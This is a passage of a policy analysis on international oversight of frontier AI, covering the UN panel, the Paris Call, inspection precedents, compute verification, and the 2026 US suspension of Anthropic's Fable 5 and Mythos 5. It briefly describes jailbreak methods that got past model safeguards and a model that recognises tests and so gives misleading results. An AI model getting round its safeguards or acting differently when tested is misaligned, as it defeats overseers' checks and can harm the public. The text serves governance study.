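Another objection is that the panel gave much more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining how it chose. Tucker and colleagues note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. They ask the panel to publish its methods, show where members disagreed, and set up a committee to decide when a member should withdraw from a discussion. In February, Britain's representative had similarly urged the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

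The remaining question is whether governments can filter what the panel writes, as they openly do with reports on climate change. Governments help choose the questions that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) examines, review its drafts, and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment. Each cycle takes six or seven years, and Oweke says approval has become harder as climate policy has become more politicised.

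The resolution contains no such approval step for the AI panel. Developing countries had wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a bigger say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks. An Oxford proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have added a council of 40 member states to a smaller committee of experts, but the Assembly chose a simpler design.

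The panel does not appear to have replied publicly to Tucker and colleagues, but Bengio had answered part of their criticism in advance. He said at the launch that people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. The report states that members had full discretion over its content. Its UN drafting staff also took instructions on substance from the panel, which provides some of the separation between panel and secretariat that the critics want. None of this answers the complaints about money, members' interests or the choice of topics.

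The advantage of line-by-line approval is that a government finds it harder to dismiss a sentence it has approved. But the finding about developer goodwill might have been cut if the American and Chinese delegations could each have objected to the wording. Because neither government had to accept the finding, either can ignore it. Even so, for a body that examines companies governments want to protect, freedom to publish is probably more important than government approval.

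Governments still have some indirect influence over the panel. They appointed its members, whose terms run until February 2029. When the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, the UN's wider digital agreement, in the session that opens in September 2027, it may decide whether the panel continues. The panel might avoid offending powerful states in the hope of being renewed, though nothing in the July report suggests that it has.

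### From Geneva to Bridgetown

Co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia led the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also proposed a voluntary pledge under which no company would release a system accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight.

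Interest among governments has grown quickly. Global Issues reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in September, up from three in 2017. On 16 September Guterres urged global competitors in AI to cooperate and warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

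More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes and other organisations attended the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, according to Xinhua. Guterres asked states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He said it should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this alone. He also wanted countries to share lessons from serious incidents and near misses.

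The reported proposal does not specify who would carry out the independent evaluation, and it includes no penalty for a developer that refuses it. States could assign the evaluation to a new UN body, a group of national institutes or private auditors. Each choice would raise different problems of access and control. An inspectorate with a legal right of entry would need a treaty.

The summit's statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, instead urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, Xinhua reports. Participants also suggested regional pools of the processors that run AI models. A government with more computing power and trained staff could eventually test models itself, but it would still need a developer's permission to access one before release.

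### What different states want

States still largely hold the positions they took in February. The United States opposes any UN role in overseeing AI. According to The Express Tribune, American regulators are unlikely to intervene at home either.

China supports UN work on AI but wants it to concentrate on development. At the February vote, its representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and the UN's summary does not mention outside tests of companies. Guterres (2026) praised President Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative in his July speech in Shanghai, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*. Beijing risks little by supporting the UN while the UN cannot examine Chinese models. Its attitude might change if a framework included evaluators with real access.

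Many developing countries want more influence over rules that others now write. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for comprehensive international frameworks in which developing countries have a fair part. Asked at Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said it should be a condition of the sale, allAfrica reports. She also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

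Barbados could write both conditions into its own law or contracts without the UN. But it would have little bargaining power, because a developer that disliked the terms could stop selling there and lose little revenue. If fifty countries adopted the same terms, leaving would cost the developer much more. In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron similarly suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, his initiative on AI security, before they could enter a market. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call.

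Shared definitions and incident reports are more feasible than binding inspection because they don't require any government to let inspectors into its companies. An AFP report in The Express Tribune calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete, which is fair for binding inspection, at least for now, but too pessimistic for these measures.

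### Testing in local languages

The UN could help countries test models in their own languages almost immediately. Models are often less safe in languages with little digital text, and the scientific panel stressed the value of this testing in a brief published the day before the Bridgetown summit. Anyone who can use a released model can run these tests without secret knowledge or special access.

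If a country repeated the black-box test of 3,000 ordinary prompts in its main language, and a native speaker needed one minute to check each answer, the checking would take 50 hours.

The panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages already have enough speakers and data to be meaningfully included in AI systems. Checking 1,000 of them would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. No national institute is likely to do that alone, and none employs speakers of all those languages. A large group of countries could share the work if they used similar prompts and agreed on what counted as a dangerous answer. The comparable evaluations and common terms that Guterres has requested would help them do this.

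Guterres said in July that more than 20 member states had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity. If those centres tested a model and found that it explained in Swahili how to run a scam but refused to in English, the developer would have a specific fault to fix. But the tests would come too late to prevent the model's release, and they would reveal little about attackers who write unusual prompts or about sabotage inside a company.

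### After Guterres

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the UN had not chosen his successor when he spoke in Bridgetown. He said he would advise the next Secretary-General that humanity must properly control AI if it is to "maintain control of our world". The framework is Guterres's own proposal, not a decision of the General Assembly, so his successor does not have to take it up. The new Secretary-General will have to find money for the panel and decide how hard to press the United States, which opposes the work and is an important contributor to the UN's budget.

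States can continue through the existing process without Guterres. The second Dialogue meets in New York in 2027, and under the resolution its co-chairs are to hold talks between governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact that autumn, close to the end of Guterres's one-year deadline. States could use those talks to agree on testing methods and incident reports. They could also give more work to the panel, which has said that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

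## What international inspection would require

In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier models that goes further than anything the UN has agreed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It does not specify whether the institution would have inspectors or what they could examine.

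On 24 November, Guterres cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as precedents, telling the Security Council that people trust them because the world held their makers to account, Xinhua reports. In aviation and nuclear energy, however, national regulators do most of the oversight. The international agencies mainly check what governments have declared or promised.

### Nuclear, aviation and chemical inspections

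The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for air safety and audits states, not airlines. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons for every member.

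| | Nuclear safeguards | Aviation audits | Chemical weapons inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they inspect? | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | National aviation regulators | Declared weapons, former weapons factories and some industrial plants |
| Who consents? | The state, through a safeguards agreement | The state, through an agreement with ICAO | The state, by joining the convention |
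| What may inspectors see? | Records, material, samples and camera footage | The regulator's laws, files and staff | Records, samples and staff, with some protection for secrets |
| What follows a breach? | The agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council | ICAO publishes serious concerns, and other states may restrict flights | Members can suspend the state's rights and refer grave cases to the UN |

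States accept nuclear safeguards in exchange for civilian nuclear technology, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks declared material through each facility, visits sites, monitors them remotely, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If these methods don't provide enough information, the agency can request a special inspection (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). But the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access, is optional.

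Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has ever requested one.

The host of a challenge inspection can also limit what inspectors see. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, provided it tries to answer the inspectors' concerns another way. Inspectors at a chemical plant could still take samples from tanks and pipes, but most of the evidence at an AI company would be on the computers, so an AI treaty could not copy this rule unchanged.

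All three agencies depend on governments to act on their findings. For nuclear safeguards the last resort is the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with the same procedure could put pressure on many countries, but not on the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

### Thailand and Iraq

ICAO's audit of Thailand shows how a body that cannot punish governments can change their behaviour. In early 2015 its auditors found serious problems in how Thai officials certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and in June ICAO published a formal warning. In December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its international airlines, and ICAO lifted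 the warning in October 2017.

Thailand made the reforms because other governments acted on the audit and because it earns a lot from tourists who arrive by air. Nobody can say how many accidents the reforms prevented, if any.

Iraq is the best-known failure of nuclear inspection. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. The earlier inspectors had missed it because they were checking Iraq's declarations, which left it out.

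An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres could miss undeclared ones, as the International Atomic Energy Agency missed undeclared nuclear work in Iraq. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, but its members did not approve the model text until 1997.

### Where AI differs

International inspectors already visit privately owned chemical factories, so private ownership is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Governments that join the Chemical Weapons Convention agree to pass laws requiring companies to admit inspectors, and American law allows officials to get a warrant if an owner refuses. Protecting trade secrets is a bigger problem, because an inspector who left with a model's weights would have the whole product, while a visitor to a chemical plant might learn only part of a manufacturing process.

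The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know how large a loss they need to detect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent threshold, and that without one, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's structure but not its ability to verify anything. Software is also much easier to copy than uranium, which makes it harder to track.

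A model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Somebody could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. The original would remain, so an inventory check wouldn't reveal the copying.

AI also changes faster than treaties do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours such an agency, responds that the first nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that an AI agency could also begin with narrow duties. Starting that way is reasonable for the first year, but the Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and many generations of AI models would appear in that time. An AI agency would therefore need authority to revise its technical rules without a new treaty each time.

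AI's military value may be the hardest difference to deal with. The nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons while others give them up, and many of the others have always resented it. The chemical convention treats all states alike, but it bans a weapon that most armies were willing to do without. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to give up AI, and inspectors examining a company's best model might be looking at a tool its government uses for spying. A treaty could exempt military sites, as the UN panel's mandate does, but a state could then move a forbidden project to one.

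These differences explain why, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found, most studies that use the IAEA as a model also stress its limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes the nuclear and chemical systems as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

### What inspectors could check

Research on verification has concentrated on computers because they are the hardest part of AI development to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that reported test results are authentic.

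Big data centres need a lot of power and distinctive cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Satellites might miss smaller sites.

Records can also help inspectors locate AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips. It looked only for large sites and relied mostly on public sources, so governments could presumably find more by using subpoenas and intelligence agencies.

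New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think an agency could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. As the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls, they expect the search for already hidden chips to fail first.

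A rough calculation suggests that a site slightly too small for satellites to find reliably could already train a model that European law presumes to carry systemic risk. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training might use 40% of that. A hidden site with 10,000 of these chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days, and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 290 days.

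To check training runs at a declared site, inspectors have to establish what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence: security features built into the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle detect violations without the others, so a violator would have to evade all six.

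An inspector could require a developer to keep records of a training run, then check them by repeating randomly chosen parts of the run. Suppose a developer divides its records into 10,000 segments and falsifies 2% of them. An inspector who repeated 150 segments would have about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified segment (1 − 0.98^150), using 1.5% of the original computing. The method works only if the developer cannot predict which segments will be chosen and a repeated segment gives nearly the same result as before. It cannot detect work that the developer left out of the records, so inspectors would also want to compare the declared work with the site's electricity use.

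The host may suspect that a monitoring device will steal its model, and the inspectors may suspect that the host has tampered with the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a group of chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. The recordings are raw evidence that somebody still has to analyse.

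Baker and colleagues judge that states could use whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, though nobody knows how well these methods would work against a determined government. They expect methods based on chips and sensors to be open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states that ordinary visits to data centres are possible now, but that they need many inspectors and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

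To verify a company's reported test results, an inspector first has to know that the company tested the same model it later released. The company could compute a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, at the time of the test and again at release. The inspector could then repeat some of the tests on a computer that both sides had checked. These steps would catch a company that invented a score or switched models, but they would not show whether the tests were any good. A model that recognises tests could produce authentic results that are still misleading. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that, for any technical rule, somebody still has to work out separately whether compliance makes anyone safer.

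Small-scale research is almost impossible to police. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small worldwide. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale. Scher's admission that part of a halt would be so hard to verify is more credible because his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

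### A treaty agency

The most ambitious design is an agency with its own inspectors and a treaty that grants them access. Some developers have asked for something similar. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could help the world coordinate, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

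Such an agency could be fairly small at first. Scher notes that the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Placing ten resident inspectors at each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would require 90 people. They could examine a company's conduct as well as its models, and would be present when something went wrong during a test. Searching for hidden computing sites would require far more people, and probably help from national intelligence agencies.

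It is difficult to find an incentive that would persuade the United States and China to consent to inspection. Non-nuclear states accepted nuclear inspectors partly because they wanted reactors and fuel, but the two leading AI powers already have advanced AI. An inspection agency could mainly offer each country assurance that the other was following the same rules. That assurance might be very valuable if both governments feared the same disaster. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as a threat that pushed rivals to cooperate quickly. The US government currently opposes any international oversight of AI.

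The next opportunity may come during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which has signed the Norwegian and Finnish call.

### Certified regulators and trade rules

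In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a country's regulator enforced minimum standards. Members would refuse to import products containing AI from an uncertified country, and would stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* traces the idea to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering.

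Under this design, foreign inspectors would read the regulator's files and question its staff, as ICAO's auditors do, without needing to see a model's weights. Governments might accept this more readily than foreign inspectors in laboratories. Countries without frontier developers could also take part as buyers, since the sanction depends on their markets.

But other countries would find it much harder to treat the United States the way Thailand's neighbours and trading partners treated Thailand. A country that banned American AI would lose many of the best models and perhaps the software its hospitals and banks depend on. Without a credible threat of a ban, certification would put pressure mainly on small countries, which build few frontier models. The United States also has no regulator with power over frontier models for the organisation to certify. It has only a voluntary scheme with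 unpublished rules.

Even a certified regulator can miss a dangerous product. ICAO audited the United States, and the FAA still approved the 737 MAX. An auditor who checks that a regulator has sound procedures and enough staff might not learn what the regulator overlooked in a particular model.

### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, each country's institute would test the models developed there, and other countries would accept the results. The United States and the European Union already do something similar with inspections of medicine factories. This would require agreed testing methods, but no new agency and perhaps no treaty. A company would face one set of tests instead of a separate set in each country, and fewer people would handle an unreleased model.

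The disadvantage is that other countries would have to rely on the institute with the strongest reason to protect the developer. Aviation regulators routinely accept much of one another's work, but after the two 737 MAX crashes European officials insisted on reviewing the redesigned aircraft themselves. Countries could reduce the risk by accepting a result only if a second institute had repeated a random part of the test, as the back-checks in Gujarat did. That would require the home government to let a foreign team use the model, which the White House tried to delay in September.

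### The network of institutes

The nearest thing to a basis for mutual recognition is a network of government AI institutes. It compares ways of testing models but does not certify any of them. The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union as founding members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

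Its members have run several joint tests. In one, led by Singapore, they tried more than 6,000 translated prompts on two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards varied in strength with the language and the kind of harm. The automated graders also varied in reliability, so people still had to check the answers. In a later exercise, members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and weaknesses in cybersecurity.

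This work would help any of the three designs, because inspectors from different countries must be able to agree on what a result means. The language test was relatively easy to arrange, since both models were open-weight. The network has no right to see a closed model, membership does not oblige a government to share its results, and China was not a founding member.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron launched on 9 November 2026, gives the network a small part. In the full text, available on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers recognise that the network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Doing both could let outsiders compare results across countries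 much more easily.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies that signed on the first day. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch government's list the next day added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and dropped the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation.

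The wording was also still changing. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification".

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promise ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This would cover the kind of test in which several of this year's break-ins happened. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. On serious incidents, the signers recognise the value of sharing information promptly and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

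The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep this promise without changing anything it does. The text also commits signers to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires little in a country whose authorities have set none.

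The declaration has no deadlines, no penalties and no body to check whether the signers keep their commitments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it also sets no common limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. But Macron got OpenAI and Anthropic to sign the same text as several governments, which may make it harder for either company to argue later that outside evaluation is wrong in principle.

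Macron's Bridgetown proposal would make the Call's principles a condition of market access. It resembles Trager's plan but would apply the condition to companies rather than countries. This would add a penalty for noncompliance, which the Call lacks, and participating governments could impose it without American or Chinese consent.

As written, though, the principles are too loose to serve as a condition of sale. If a signature were enough, Google and Meta could sign without changing their practices. To exclude a company for breaking the principles, governments would have to decide which models need outside evaluation, who counts as a qualified evaluator, how much access the evaluator gets and by what date. They would also have to be willing to block products that many of their citizens use every day.

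## From an adverse finding to a binding order

If governments made outside evaluation a condition of sale, as Macron suggests, they would also have to decide what happens when a model fails. Officials' responses could range from raising the problem privately with the developer to ordering the model withdrawn from all customers.

### The ladder from advice to compulsion

These responses form a ladder, and each higher step takes more of the decision out of the developer's hands.

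| Response | Legal basis it needs | Right of appeal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | An agreement that gives the testers access | None needed, because the developer can ignore the warning | The developer releases the model anyway and the public never hears of the problem |
| Public report | Permission to publish, in law or in the access agreement | A chance to reply before publication | The report comes out after the release, or teaches attackers the method |
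| Required response | A law that makes the developer answer by a deadline | A court can cancel a demand that exceeds the law | The developer sends a persuasive answer that officials cannot check |
| Condition on release | A law that lets an authority hold a model back until the developer meets a stated requirement | A review that finishes before the planned release or soon after it | The requirement is vague, or the developer releases the model in another country |
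| Order to withdraw | A law that defines the danger and lets an authority act at once | A quick hearing before a judge who can suspend the order | The finding is wrong, or people have already copied the model |

A private warning works well when the developer wants to fix the problem. OpenAI, for example, fixed the problem in ChatGPT Agent within a day of CAISI's warning. Requiring a response helps most when the developer would rather say nothing. An authority might give the company three days to explain either how it has repaired a safeguard or why it will release the model anyway. The company would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to give its reasons in writing, and a court could later hold a false answer against it.

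The top two steps need a much faster appeal than courts usually provide, because the model could be out of use before an ordinary lawsuit ended. A law could let an order take effect immediately and expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Officials could then act before fully proving their case, but would have to prove it soon afterwards.

A government that has warned a developer and received a poor answer can defend an order more easily than one that starts with the order. It cannot always go step by step, though, because for an open-weight model only a condition on release would work.

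Officials can also impose a condition without using any law. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. Because this was only a request, neither OpenAI nor the customers who had to wait had an order to appeal against.

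### A weakness found two weeks before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March, outside testers discover that disguising questions in a certain way gets past the model's safeguards and produces detailed help with making a biological weapon. The company considers the weakness minor and wants to keep the release date.

The UN panel would probably not learn of the finding until somebody published it. It could discuss the general problem in a brief weeks or months later, or in its next annual report. The Secretary-General could publicly appeal to the company on the day the news came out.

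Britain's AISI could warn the company on 1 March and offer to test a repair. Two weeks might be just enough time, since Anthropic trained and tested a new safeguard in a little over two weeks that June. If the company refused, AISI could inform ministers, who could press it to wait, but no AI law lets them delay the release. AISI could also publish, though a detailed report before the repair would help attackers. In June, a peer described a similar situation in the House of Lords, concerning the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos.

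In the United States, the June executive order would help little because its benchmark measures only hacking ability. The civilian testing centre could warn the company under its voluntary agreement, but the Commerce Department could do far more with export law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department may privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that might involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Such a letter could arrive within days and take effect the same evening. But it would cover only foreign users, so a company that could check nationality might still release the model to Americans, including any who wanted to make a weapon.

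The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal powers, but it can use them in time only if it hears about the finding soon enough, and EU law does not oblige British or American testers to pass it on. The office could question the company on the day it found out, but the usual sequence of requesting documents, evaluating the model and demanding a repair would probably take longer than two weeks, and a fine would take longer still. The European Commission could instead order interim measures to keep the model off the EU market, in principle within a few days, and the testers' finding would supply much of the evidence it needed. The Commission has not announced any such order so far, and one would not stop a release in the United States.

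### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American route is the only one of these that a government has used against a frontier model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards because Anthropic built it for the general public. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026, but limited Mythos to a few partners. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release.

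Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model and gave the company less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

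The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department gave this risk as its reason, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country, including Britain and Canada.

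It is doubtful that either ground covers what Anthropic's customers were doing. They send text to Anthropic's computers and receive text back, and the weights never leave the company. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

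A day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein still considered the authority plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include such information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter targeted the models themselves and named no particular kind of answer. The essay also considers the argument that foreign companies could copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. It finds this argument weak because the same rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

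Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but at first gave the company only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had used the method to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

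The government's supporters describe the danger differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The two accounts may partly reflect different views of what counts as dangerous, but Anthropic's is easier to test because it names the models compared. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also reports the opposing view that a company that keeps calling its product dangerous should expect a government to believe it.

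On 26 June the department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

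No court ruled on the order, so the department kept its power without having to defend it in court. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the models came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, which was understandable because it needed its models back within days and would need the department's goodwill for its next release.

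The US government withdrew two leading models worldwide without an agreed test, a published threshold or, as far as the public record shows, an independent check of Amazon's result. The civilian testing centre examined Fable 5's safeguards during the suspension. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both the old and new versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers rated the safeguards more highly than the order implied.

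The order might still have been reasonable if officials had secret intelligence that someone was preparing to use the method. Officials have to be able to use an emergency power before they know all the facts. But a settled process could have allowed for this, for example by letting a judge with a security clearance see the intelligence within a few days.

### The cost of wrong results

Anthropic believes the order was a false alarm. Any authority that can block models will block some safe ones and miss some dangerous ones.

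Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Blocking every flagged model would stop 4 dangerous models and an average of 9.5 safe ones, and would miss 1 dangerous model. Only about 30% of the blocked models (4 out of 13.5) would be dangerous.

This test would be quite useful to an advisory body, because a warning that is right 30% of the time justifies a few days of closer study. If a warning automatically blocked the model, however, seven of every ten blocks would be mistakes. Developers would challenge them in court and often win. Officials could also hide favouritism more easily, since nobody would be surprised when a safe model failed.

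Whether such a test is worth using depends on the harm at stake. Blocking every flagged model prevents 4 dangerous releases but causes 9.5 needless delays, so it is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless delay (9.5 divided by 4). A release that helped someone start an epidemic would far exceed that threshold, so even a poor test could justify a short delay. But the number of needless delays per dangerous release prevented depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 in 200 were dangerous, that number would be about 25.

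The authority could hold every flagged model for a week while another team tested it, and continue the block only if the model failed again. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the number of safe models under a lasting block would fall from 9.5 to about 1, but the number of dangerous models stopped would also fall, from 4 to 3.2. Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, whereas a second test of the same quality would block fewer safe models but let more dangerous ones through.

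A better standard for judging results would also help. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The standard would score a method of defeating safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily an attacker could find it. Amazon's method would have scored low on added ability if weaker models could do the same work. The biological weakness in the invented case might score high on added ability but work for only one kind of harm, so adding up the four scores could understate the danger. Since these companies sell models or invest in developers, a public authority should set the level at which it will act.

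When a test misses a dangerous model, the victims are often people who never used it. The developer earned money from the release and knows the model best, so it should generally pay for the harm, even if the model passed an official test. Otherwise a pass would protect developers from liability, and they would have little reason to look for dangers the test left out. One objection is that a developer that cooperated fully would be no better off than one that hid its results. The law could address this by fining only the developer that hid its results, while requiring both to compensate their victims.

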